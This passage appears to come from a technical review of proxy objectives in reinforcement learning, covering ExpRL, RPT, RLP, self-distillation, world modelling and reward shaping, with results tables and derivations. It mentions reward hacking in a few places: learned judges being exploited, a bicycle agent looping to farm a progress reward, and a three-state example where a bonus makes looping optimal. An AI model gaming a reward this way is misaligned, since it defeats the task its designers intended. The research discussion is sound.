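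Next-token training on human writing can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy at this stage. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on human solutions to hard mathematics problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 46.5% to 6.0%, and recovered only to 26.6% after 500 updates of reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more next-token training on competition mathematics, and its accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7%.

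Both models could already reason at length. Next-token training makes a model write more like the text it is trained on, and people mostly write down finished solutions, without the false starts and checks that a reasoning model uses to find them. A model that hasn't been trained to reason has less reasoning ability to lose. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) gave a 1.7-billion-parameter base model a billion more tokens of ordinary pretraining. Its average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.4% to 30.8%, but its science average fell from 34.5% to 32.0%.

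### Mid-training with rewards for partial solutions

ExpRL uses the human solutions without asking the model to imitate them. Xiang and colleagues chose problems that their model had failed in all 64 attempts. The model tries each problem again without seeing the solution, and a second copy of the same model acts as a judge. The judge compares the attempt with the human solution and gives a score $\tilde s$ from 1 to 5, which becomes a reward between 0 and 1:

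$$s = \frac{\tilde s - 1}{4}.$$

The instructions tell the judge to verify rather than solve, and to give no credit for steps the attempt leaves out. After 230 updates, training switches to the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

Unlike a pass-or-fail verdict, a graded score can still rank the attempts in a group when all ten fail. If the judge gives eight of the attempts 0.25 and the other two 0.5, their advantages are $-0.5$ and $+2$ respectively, and the model learns to write more attempts like the better two.

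A score with five levels carries at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, only slightly more than a verdict can carry. But these bits are new information, because they come from the human solution, which contains intermediate steps that nobody could recover from a list of verdicts.

Averaging the results over four sets of competition mathematics problems gives the following comparison:

| Mid-training method | Pass@1 after mid-training | Pass@16 after mid-training | Pass@1 after right-or-wrong RL |
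|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 68.4% | |
| Imitating human solutions | 4.8% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards | 44.0% | 69.0% | 48.2% |
| Self-distillation | 41.8% | 67.4% | 48.8% |
| ExpRL, one score per attempt | 46.4% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| ExpRL, scores for each step | 46.6% | 70.3% | 51.3% |

ExpRL finished three to four points ahead of GRPO. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to broader coverage, meaning the model can find more kinds of solution, but pass@16 rose by only two or three points. The benchmarks are also small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth more than three points.

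In a further experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, ExpRL outperformed GRPO on mathematics but not on coding. ExpRL raised the mathematics average from 15.4% to 31.0%, compared with 24.9% for GRPO. On a coding benchmark, it raised accuracy from 36.5% to 41.9%, while GRPO reached 55.0%. Running a program against its tests already gives a reliable reward, and similarity to the reference solution is a poor measure of progress because a correct program can look nothing like the reference.

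### Next-token prediction during reinforcement learning

Trainers can also keep next-token prediction going during reinforcement learning. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT that learned from a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard language tasks, so OpenAI added a next-token loss on pretraining text:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

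The text contains plenty of information that the reward does not, but little of it is about the rewarded task. OpenAI added the loss to preserve old abilities, and it reduced the damage to them.

Two methods from 2025 reward a model for reasoning that helps it predict text. Ordinary next-token training can't teach this reasoning directly, because documents rarely contain the thoughts that would lead a reader to the next word.

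In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), from Microsoft Research, the model reads the beginning of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts what comes next. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the prediction matches the text}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Dong and colleagues illustrate Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) with a version of LeCun's cake made entirely of cherries, which stand for reinforcement learning. Learning whether a guessed token was correct provides less information on average than seeing the token itself, so RPT uses the text less efficiently in order to train the model's reasoning.

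Dong and colleagues used the text of 4,428 competition problems with solutions, and trained only on tokens that were hard for a small model to predict. On the hardest tokens, the original model had an accuracy of 20.4% when it predicted directly, and the trained model scored 23.8% when it reasoned first. The original model scored only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so some of the training probably taught the model how to do this unusual task at all. RPT also helped later reinforcement learning. After both models trained on the same 256 problems, the RPT model solved 58.3% of a 200-problem test set and the original model solved 52.7%, a difference of about 11 problems.

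In this experiment, RPT came after ordinary pretraining and after the model had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Despite its name, it is therefore a better example of mid-training than of pretraining.

NVIDIA's RLP replaces the verdict with a graded reward. The model reads the text so far, $x_{<t}$, and writes a thought $c_t$. Its reward is the improvement in its prediction of the next token:

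$$r(c_t) = \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log_2 \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $\bar p$ is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't write a thought. If the copy gives the next token a probability of one eighth and the thought raises this to one half, the reward is 2 bits. A thought that makes the prediction worse gets a negative reward. Averaged over possible next tokens, the reward equals the reduction in log loss, so RLP rewards the model for reducing the same quantity that pretraining minimises.

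RLP applies the reward only to the tokens of the thought and adds no ordinary next-token loss. Prediction is therefore a proxy reward rather than an auxiliary loss, because the reward depends on the thought the model generates. Hatamizadeh and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the model partly to prevent reward hacking.

They then gave models with and without RLP the same further training, first on worked solutions and then with verifiable rewards. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science:

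| Model | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, original | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| 1.7B, more ordinary pretraining | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| 1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| 12B, original | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| 12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

The 12-billion-parameter model's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of its early gain probably came from skills that later training teaches anyway, such as reasoning before answering a multiple-choice question. Its final lead also depends on how it is measured. In science, RLP was ahead when the models gave their most likely answers, but the original model led 66.9% to 64.8% when they sampled answers at random.

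RLP uses a lot of compute, because the model may write up to 2,048 tokens of thought to get a reward for one token of text. Hatamizadeh and colleagues checked whether the extra compute explained the gain by running ordinary pretraining on 35 times as much text, which used about the same compute as RLP. RLP still scored higher, 43.4% to 38.0%. With equal compute, it also beat their own run of RPT by about 7 points, as one would expect if a graded reward preserves more of the information in each token.

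RPT and RLP both add to the information a task reward provides, because the model can learn things from ordinary text that it would not learn from having its answers graded. This text was already available for pretraining, but the two methods use it to train a different behaviour.

### Predicting what the environment returns

An agent that uses websites or software tools also receives text in response to its actions, such as web pages and error messages. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents to predict these responses, much as SPR did for agents that play Atari games.

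Their method, implicit world modelling, starts with recordings of an expert completing tasks. At each state $s_i$ in a recording, the agent proposes several actions that the expert did not take. It tries each action $a_i^j$ and records the next state, $s_i^j$. The model then trains to predict these states:

$$L_{\text{world}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j).$$

An agent learning to book flights, for example, might try an invalid date and learn to predict the resulting error. The same network then trains to imitate the expert's actions. The method needs no reward, but the expert's recordings still determine what the agent learns to do.

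Zhang and colleagues compared imitation with and without world modelling on eight benchmarks, using three models and the same number of training steps. World modelling helped in all 24 cases. The gain was largest on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a question-answering task with a search engine, the gains were between one and three points. On WebShop, an agent trained with world modelling and one eighth of the expert recordings outperformed an agent trained by imitation alone on all of them.

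The advantage also lasted through reinforcement learning. On three benchmarks, GRPO reached a higher final success rate when it started from a model trained on the environment's responses than when it started from one trained by imitation. The gap narrowed in some runs but never reversed. GRPO did worst when it started from the original language model.

These gains could come from the environment's responses or simply from training on more text. Zhang and colleagues' results with a related method, self-reflection, help to distinguish these explanations. In self-reflection, the model sees the outcomes of the expert's action and of its own alternatives, explains in writing why the expert's choice was better, and trains on the explanation together with the expert's action. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop from 47.3% to 58.2%. When the model explained the expert's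 actions without seeing any alternatives or outcomes, training on its explanations lowered the rate to 25.0%, so the model's own text evidently wasn't enough to produce the gain.

A further comparison used the alternative actions but not their outcomes. It trained the model only to prefer the expert's action, using a standard method, direct preference optimisation. The model's success rate reached 53.1% before training collapsed, compared with 58.6% for world modelling. The outcomes therefore seem to add information that the expert's choices don't contain, although the instability of preference optimisation makes it an imperfect control. Among the methods for language models, world modelling is the clearest case of new information, because the agent learns from events that nobody had recorded in a training set.

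*Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) adapted world modelling to agents without expert recordings, as a baseline for its own method. The model attempts each training task four times, and the trainer samples three actions and responses from the highest-scoring attempt. Choosing attempts by score reintroduces reward, though only to select data. It may also discard many of the error messages that made the original agent's mistakes useful.

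### Self-distillation

A model can also use an error message to evaluate an attempt it has already made. World modelling trains the model to predict the message, but self-distillation provides the message as a hint. The model recomputes the probabilities for each token of its attempt with the hint in context, and is then trained to give the same probabilities without it.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO. The model acts as a student when it sees only the problem $x$, and as its own teacher when it also sees feedback $f$. For an attempt $y$ by the student, the loss adds up the differences between their predictions:

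$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big).$$

The symbol $\text{sg}$ stops the gradient, so the student moves towards the teacher and not the reverse. The gradient is a policy gradient in which every possible next token $a$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(a) = \log_2 \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

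In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The user replies that the list shouldn't include $n$. Given this reply, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its answer that includes $n$ and leaves the probabilities of most other tokens unchanged. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

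### What would an ideal teacher add?

We can work out what these advantages would be if the teacher were perfect. Its predictions would then come from $\pi^*$, the always-successful policy closest to the original model. Let $p(y_{\le t})$ be the chance that the model eventually succeeds if it continues from the first $t$ tokens. Then

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{p(y_{\le t})}{p(y_{<t})}, \qquad A_t = \log_2 \frac{p(y_{\le t})}{p(y_{<t})}.$$

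A token that lowers the chance of success from 40% to 10% gets an advantage of $-2$. A token that makes no difference gets zero, as would most of the steps the maze agent takes while walking in a circle. Over a successful attempt, the advantages add up to $-\log_2 p(x)$, which is the information in the verdict "right". If the pass rate $p(x)$ is one in eight, the ideal teacher divides 3 bits among the tokens according to how much each one changed the chance of success.

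Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, prove a related result for a softer teacher that keeps failures but makes them rarer, $\pi^* \propto \pi\, e^{R/\beta}$. For a whole attempt,

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where $Z$ is a constant for each problem. The teacher's preference is therefore the reward, rescaled and with a baseline subtracted. On any one problem, moving towards this teacher and following the policy gradient lead in the same direction on average. A perfect teacher could still save many attempts, because it would identify a mistake at once, while GRPO has to average over many attempts to find it.

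A real teacher has to get its knowledge from the feedback, and the source of the feedback determines whether self-distillation adds information. By the same argument that limits a verdict to one bit, an update computed from an attempt $\tau$ and feedback $f$ satisfies

$$I(g; S) \le H(f \mid \tau).$$

An error message can carry hundreds of bits, and a reference solution even more. But SDPO also works without either, by showing the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. The update then depends only on the model's own attempts and their pass/fail verdicts, so 16 attempts provide at most 16 bits. In that case, self-distillation may give thousands of tokens a target, but it only spreads the existing reward across them.

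### Does self-distillation work on new problems?

Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. They also varied the feedback given to the model, which started at 27.9% accuracy. After 60 updates, it reached 39.9% with error messages and other program output, 42.6% with its own successful attempts, and 48.3% with both. Spreading the existing reward was therefore useful, and new information from the environment helped further.

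To separate the effect of richer feedback from that of token-level credit, Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the teacher's advantages over each attempt, giving every token in the attempt the same weight. This still beat GRPO, but weighting each token separately worked better.

The teacher worked better when it was updated slowly, like the target network in SPR. When the teacher was always the latest version of the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. With a slowly updated copy as the teacher, accuracy reached 49.3%.

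However, the coding evaluation used the same problems as training. Hübotter and colleagues had held back half of the test cases for each problem, but no whole problems. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate sets of problems for training and testing. After 200 updates, accuracy on the new problems had changed as follows:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
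| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO improved by 17 to 18 points on held-back test cases for the training problems, so it had learned to solve those problems and not just to pass particular tests. It also produced fewer distinct solutions to each problem than GRPO. Both findings suggest that the student memorised solutions it had seen through the teacher. For both Qwen models, GRPO eventually overtook SDPO even on the training problems, but a comparison after 80 updates would not have shown this.

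In the science experiments, which had used separate test questions from the start, Hübotter and colleagues reported an average of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the two methods performed similarly on the subject used for training but differently on other subjects. After training on chemistry, SDPO's average accuracy in three other sciences and tool use fell by 16.6 points, while GRPO's rose by 1.6. SDPO lost accuracy on other subjects in four of five such experiments. Hübotter and colleagues had found slightly less forgetting with SDPO than with GRPO, but they measured it on general benchmarks after training on code.

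Adhinarta and colleagues also examined OPSD, a method that shows the teacher a reference solution. The solution barely changed the teacher's probabilities, and feedback doesn't help unless it changes them, even though it may contain thousands of bits. Most of the reported gain came from running the teacher, but not the student, in the model's "thinking" mode.

These results are strong evidence against replacing GRPO with SDPO, but weaker evidence against using SDPO to solve a single problem. Hübotter and colleagues also let a model train on one hard programming question while trying to solve it. On questions that the original model almost never solved in 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. Here it does no harm if the model memorises what it learns about the question, and error messages provide a signal before the first success,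 when GRPO has none.

### Combining self-distillation with reward

If the teacher can be wrong, a trainer can keep the verifier's reward and use the teacher only to supplement it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, minimise

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + \beta_k\, L_{\text{distil}}^{+} + \alpha\, L_{\text{KL}}.$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model close to a fixed reference model. The plus sign means the distillation loss applies only to attempts that score above their group's average. On a wrong attempt, a teacher may still assign high probability to tokens that look sensible in context, while the reward lowers the probability of the whole attempt. The weight $\beta_k$ rises at the start of training and falls to zero at the end, because a student without the solution can never fully match a teacher that has it.

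A 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 and 32.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 28.0% and 24.2% for GRPO. The comparison is not quite equal because the teacher was given solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so "self-distillation" here also passes on information from a stronger model, which GRPO didn't receive. RLSD, which uses a self-teacher only to reweight GRPO's tokens, scored 37.8% on AIME 2024, so how the signals were combined made little difference on that benchmark, though it mattered somewhat more on the others.

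Restricting distillation to successful attempts also prevents the method from helping at the lowest pass rates, because neither the reward nor the teacher contributes anything when every attempt in a group fails.

*Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) takes an even more cautious approach to training agents that use tools over many steps. Its teacher only adjusts how strongly the policy gradient weights each part of an attempt. In a trial run that added the teacher's loss directly, the agent scored below plain GRPO. This was a single run, and the loss weight was untuned and is missing from the records, so the result shows only that adding a distillation loss doesn't always help.

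### Scores for each step

Process rewards are an older way of giving feedback during an attempt. The scores come from a judge, usually another trained model, rather than from the data, so process rewards aren't self-supervised. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 listed them among the methods that hadn't worked. Steps were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. A learned judge also led to reward hacking, and retraining it took additional resources.

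ExpRL's version with scores for each step deals with some of these problems. It divides an attempt at the headings that the model already writes between steps, and gives the judge a human solution for comparison. If $s_t$ is the judge's score for everything up to step $t$, the advantages are

$$A_t = s_t - s_{t-1} \quad (t > 1), \qquad A_1 = s_1 - s_T.$$

Suppose the scores after four steps are 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The advantages are then $-0.75$, $+0.25$, $-0.25$ and $+0.75$. The advantages always add up to zero, so they only compare steps within an attempt, and a good attempt gets no more total credit than a bad one. Oddly, the first step gets a large negative weight here only because later steps went well. Xiang and colleagues chose this form to stop the first step from dominating the update.

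Process rewards, which score each step, beat right-or-wrong rewards but did no better than a single score for the whole attempt. After both stages of training, the model averaged 51.3% with step scores and 51.9% with a single score. With step scores, it found its first solutions to previously unsolved problems faster, but its responses also grew longer until they hit the length limit. Most of the benefit over right-or-wrong rewards seems to come from the graded comparison with a human solution, not from identifying which steps deserve credit.

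A test of the judge suggests the same source. Xiang and colleagues measured how often it gave high scores to wrong attempts or low scores to correct ones. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter judge had an average error rate of 17.8% with the correct reference solution, 39.2% with no reference, and 50.4% with the solution to a different problem, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger judges had similar error rates, but a 0.6-billion-parameter judge was close to guessing even with the correct solution.

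A judge with a reference solution therefore adds new information to training. Without one, its judgments rely only on what it has already learned, and in mathematics they were not much better than chance. Using the same human solutions for scoring also worked better than giving them to a self-teacher as a hint, with ExpRL finishing about three points ahead of self-distillation. Scoring lets the model reach the answer in its own way, while self-distillation also constrains its wording by setting a target for every token.

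## What makes a proxy objective a good one?

As the experiments with Atari agents and language models showed, extra training targets don't always help. Four properties seem to separate good proxies from bad ones:

1. The proxy carries information that the task needs.
2. Its gradient does not oppose the task's gradient.
3. If the agent receives it as reward, it leaves the best policy unchanged.
4. A designer can check its benefit cheaply.

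### Information that the task needs

Pixel reconstruction gives every pixel the same weight, regardless of its importance to the task. Suppose the agent has to catch a ball that covers 9 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. Even if leaving out the ball produces ten times as much error per pixel as is typical elsewhere, the ball accounts for only about 2% of the loss. Reducing the error in the rest of the image by 3% would lower the loss more than drawing the ball would.

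This does little harm if the background never changes, because the decoder, which draws the image from the features, can store the background in its weights. The features then only have to describe what moves. If the background is a video, the features have to describe each new frame of it, which leaves less space for the ball.

In *MuDreamer*, Burchi and Timofte (2024) tested this on 20 simulated robot tasks by replacing the plain background with real driving videos, using different videos for training and evaluation. The MuDreamer agent is a version of DreamerV3 whose features are trained to predict the reward, the end of the episode, the value and the action the agent has just taken, with no training signal from reconstruction.

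| Agent | 20 tasks, plain background | 20 tasks, video background | Cup Catch, plain | Cup Catch, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | | 48 | | 32 |
| DreamerV3 | 740 | 84 | 957 | 28 |
| MuDreamer | 785 | 517 | 931 | 905 |

With videos in the background, DreamerV3 did little better than random. In Cup Catch, where the robot has to catch a small ball, it did no better than random, while MuDreamer's score hardly changed. Images decoded from DreamerV3's features showed details of the background but not the robot's body, whereas those decoded from MuDreamer's showed the body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background, which may explain the difference in scores.

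The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the experiment used three runs per task and the DreamerV3 scores with videos come from Burchi and Timofte's own reimplementation. Two earlier agents that also avoid reconstruction, DreamerPro and TPC, averaged 445 and 373 with videos, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to MuDreamer.

Both of MuDreamer's added targets, value prediction and action prediction, improved its performance. On plain backgrounds, its average score fell from 785 to 629 without value prediction, to 648 without action prediction, and to 505 without either. Action prediction filters out backgrounds well because a passing car gives no information about how the robot moved its arm. But it would also filter out important things the agent can't control, such as a traffic light.

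Reconstruction can also miss what a single image doesn't show, such as speed. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) points out that reconstructing the current state, unlike predicting the next one, does not teach the network how the environment changes. In *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark with distracting backgrounds, networks were trained to estimate a robot's physical state, including velocity, from several consecutive images, and velocity was still the hardest part to estimate.

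### How much should an agent retain?

A network that predicts observations perfectly has to retain a great deal. Murphy gives the condition formally. If $h$ is everything the agent has seen and done so far and $\phi(h)$ is its representation, there must be a decoder $D$ such that

$$p(o' \mid h, a) = D(o' \mid \phi(h), a) \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } a.$$

The features must therefore contain everything that helps predict the next observation $o'$, including details that only help predict the next frame of a background video. An agent can act optimally with much less information.

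Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, treat the choice of what to retain as a central design decision. Identifying which of 1,024 known arcade games an agent is playing takes at most 10 bits, but identifying everything about the physical world around a robot would take more bits than any machine could store. They propose that the designer choose a simpler quantity $\tilde{\mathcal{E}}$ to learn about instead of the full environment $\mathcal{E}$, with

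$$H(\tilde{\mathcal{E}}) \ll H(\mathcal{E}).$$

An agent that learns only how much reward to expect from each action can discard everything in the images that doesn't affect its estimates.

Bisimulation makes the idea of discarding irrelevant details precise. It treats two states as equivalent if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. A graded version measures how far apart two states are:

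$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Big( |r(s_1,a) - r(s_2,a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s_2,a)\big) \Big).$$

Here $P$ gives the probabilities of the next states, and $W_d$ is the distance between two such distributions, measured with $d$ itself. If the robot has the same pose in front of two different videos, $d$ is zero. Training an encoder so that distances between feature vectors match $d$ would therefore remove the video from the features.

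But $d$ depends entirely on reward. If the agent has never found a reward, every reward in its data is zero, so the distance between every pair of states is zero, and an encoder that matches these distances gives all images the same features. MuZero's targets have the same weakness.

MuDreamer's results show signs of this problem. In one task, the robot has to swing a pole upright and gets a reward only when it succeeds. With a plain background, DreamerV3 scored 793 and MuDreamer scored 582, but MuDreamer's score fell to 0 when videos played in the background. It scored 899 on a task with an equally sparse reward in which the pole starts almost upright, so the agent receives rewards from the beginning.

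The best proxy also depends on what else trains the features. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analysed reconstruction and self-prediction mathematically in linear models, with and without distractions. They concluded that self-prediction helps as an auxiliary loss alongside reward, while reconstruction can provide more useful features when used alone.

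This may explain why self-prediction helped SPR but collapsed in pretraining without reward, and why reconstruction did badly in Labyrinth but well in Dreamer. The theory assumes linear networks, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Gradients that don't oppose the task

Useful information can still come with a gradient that makes the agent worse at the task. Let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss and $h$ the gradient of the proxy loss, both for the shared parameters. A small step of size $\alpha$ on the combined loss changes the task loss by approximately

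$$\Delta L_{\text{RL}} \approx -\alpha\left(\lVert g\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g\cdot h\right).$$

The proxy makes the task loss fall faster if $g \cdot h$ is positive and more slowly if it is negative. In the negative case, a large enough weight $\lambda$ makes the task loss rise. The cosine similarity between the two gradients has the same sign as $g \cdot h$, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

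*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the auxiliary gradient only when this cosine is not negative. Its example has a single parameter $\theta$, a task loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ and an auxiliary loss of $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$, both losses fall as $\theta$ rises, so the auxiliary loss helps. At $\theta = 5$, the gradients are equal and opposite, so training on the sum of the losses would stop there, with a task loss of 25. The rule ignores the auxiliary loss once $\theta$ is above zero, so training continues to the best value, 10.

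Du and colleagues prove that with small enough steps, the rule still leads to a point where the task gradient is zero. They don't prove that it gets there faster than training on the task alone, and they give examples where it is slower.

Du and colleagues also tested the cosine rule on agents in small grid worlds. They first trained a teacher to collect rewards of 5 and 10. They then removed the rewards of 10 and trained a new agent in the same grid, with imitation of the teacher as an auxiliary loss. The teacher could still navigate the grid, but it often headed for places that no longer held a reward. Across 1,000 grids, the average return after 10,000 training steps was about 3 with the cosine rule, compared with slightly above 1 with the reward alone, 0 with imitation alone and 1 with the sum of both.

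When the teacher was perfect for the new task, however, adding the losses worked better than the rule. The rule compares noisy estimates of the gradients, and in these experiments the policy gradient came from a single sample. Two random vectors with a million components typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero, so when noise dominates, the sign of the cosine is nearly random and the rule discards a helpful gradient about half the time. Noise can also delay the rule in detecting a harmful task. In an image-classification test, it didn't switch off an unhelpful task until about step 15,000.

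With sparse rewards, the task gradient $g$ is zero until the first success, so the cosine is undefined and the test provides no guidance when the agent depends most on its proxy. Keeping the auxiliary loss on is reasonable, since there is no task gradient for it to oppose, but the designer has to choose that loss on other grounds.

The cosine is also a poor measure of a proxy's usefulness. *Self-Supervised Generalisation with Meta Auxiliary Learning* (2019) interprets a cosine of −1 as harmful, 0 as having no effect and 1 as redundant, and concludes that the best auxiliary targets lie between 0 and 1. Du and colleagues agree that a perfectly aligned gradient is redundant, because it only increases the step size. They argue that most of the benefit comes from imperfect alignment, when the auxiliary loss builds features that the task can use later.

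If they are right, a cosine of 0 means only that the proxy has no immediate effect. Learning how corridors look from different angles may not affect the maze agent's next update but still help it a thousand updates later. Du and colleagues concede that a step that temporarily worsens the task loss could lead to better features, though they didn't see this happen. The evidence for the rule in reinforcement learning comes from imitating teachers, so it is less certain how well the rule works with self-supervised losses.

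### Proxy rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Unlike an auxiliary loss, a proxy reward can change which policy is optimal. In a 1998 bicycle-riding experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely.

A three-state example shows how this happens. An agent begins at the start state and can move from there to a checkpoint. From the checkpoint, it can move to the goal or back to the start. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, so reaching the goal in two moves gives a discounted return of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

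The designer now adds a bonus of 3 for every entry to the checkpoint. Going to the goal earns

$$3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12,$$

but moving back and forth between the start and the checkpoint earns the bonus on every second move:

$$3 + 0.9^2 \times 3 + 0.9^4 \times 3 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-0.81} \approx 15.8.$$

The best policy now never reaches the goal. A smaller bonus would avoid the problem here, since looping yields a higher return only when the bonus is above about 2.1. But this threshold falls as the discount factor rises, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it is only 0.2.

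Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus of the form already described for the maze avoids this risk. With a potential $\Phi(s)$ for every state, the extra reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

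Every potential between the first and last states appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potential at the end of the episode is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent's choices can't affect this amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode that never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero, so the same result holds for any bounded potential.

In the example, let $\Phi$ be 3 at the checkpoint and 0 elsewhere. Entering the checkpoint now adds $0.9 \times 3 - 0 = 2.7$ to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 3. Each loop has a return of $2.7 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0$. Going to the goal has a return of $2.7 + 0.9 \times (10-3) = 9$, the same as without a bonus.

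| Policy | No bonus | 3 for each entry | Potential of 3 at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the goal | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Loop forever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

If a time limit ends the episode after the looping agent's fifth move, the agent is on the checkpoint and hasn't yet received the penalty for leaving, so it keeps $0.9^5 \times 3$, or about 1.8. Setting the potential of the final state to zero removes this remainder.

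Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe too, but any other change can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the best policies.

The guarantee limits how much shaping can do. Subtracting the same $\Phi(s)$ from the value of a state and from the value of every action in it leaves the advantages unchanged:

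$$Q_\Phi(s,a) - V_\Phi(s) = \big(Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\big) - \big(V(s) - \Phi(s)\big) = A(s,a).$$

An agent that already knew the exact values would therefore get the same policy gradient with or without shaping. Real agents benefit because their value estimates start out wrong. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner makes the same updates whether it uses shaping or instead starts with value estimates based on the potential. Shaping thus gives the agent a first guess about which states are promising, which experience can correct.

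A better guess of the true values makes learning easier. In the example, the true values under the best policy are 9 at the start and 10 at the checkpoint. If the designer used these as potentials, both correct moves would earn 0 and going back from the checkpoint would earn $0.9 \times 9 - 10 = -1.9$, so the agent could recognise the mistake from a single move. But anyone who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential has to come from rougher knowledge. Ng and colleagues construct potentials from distances to the goal and from subgoals.

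Most self-supervised proxy rewards are not covered by the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A curiosity bonus, for example, rewards the agent for entering a surprising room but subtracts nothing when it leaves. The bonus usually shrinks as the agent learns to predict the room, so the harm may be temporary, but the best policy may change in the meantime.

### Cheap tests of a representation

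Testing whether a proxy helps normally means training several agents with it and several without, because scores vary a lot between runs. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) looked for a faster way in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*. They pretrained encoders with self-supervised losses on recorded play from nine Atari games, froze them, and trained a single linear layer, called a linear probe, on top. One probe predicted whether a reward occurred in a given frame, and another predicted which action an expert agent would take.

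A probe took ten minutes, whereas one reinforcement-learning run took 8 to 12 hours. Since reinforcement learning needed ten runs per game to average out the noise, the probe used up to 600 times less computation.

Reward probes predicted later performance well. Zhang and colleagues compared nine combinations of encoder, transition model and losses. Across these combinations, the rank correlation between reward-probe accuracy and the agents' average score after two hours of play is about 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. The same calculation gives about 0.53 for the action probe, for which the paper reports 0.39.

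The probe is more useful for finding bad representations than for choosing between good ones. Two of the combinations scored 67.4 and 67.7 out of 100 on the reward probe, but the agents built on them reached 0.50 and 0.83 of the human level. Another combination scored 69.0, but its agent reached only 0.58 of the human level.

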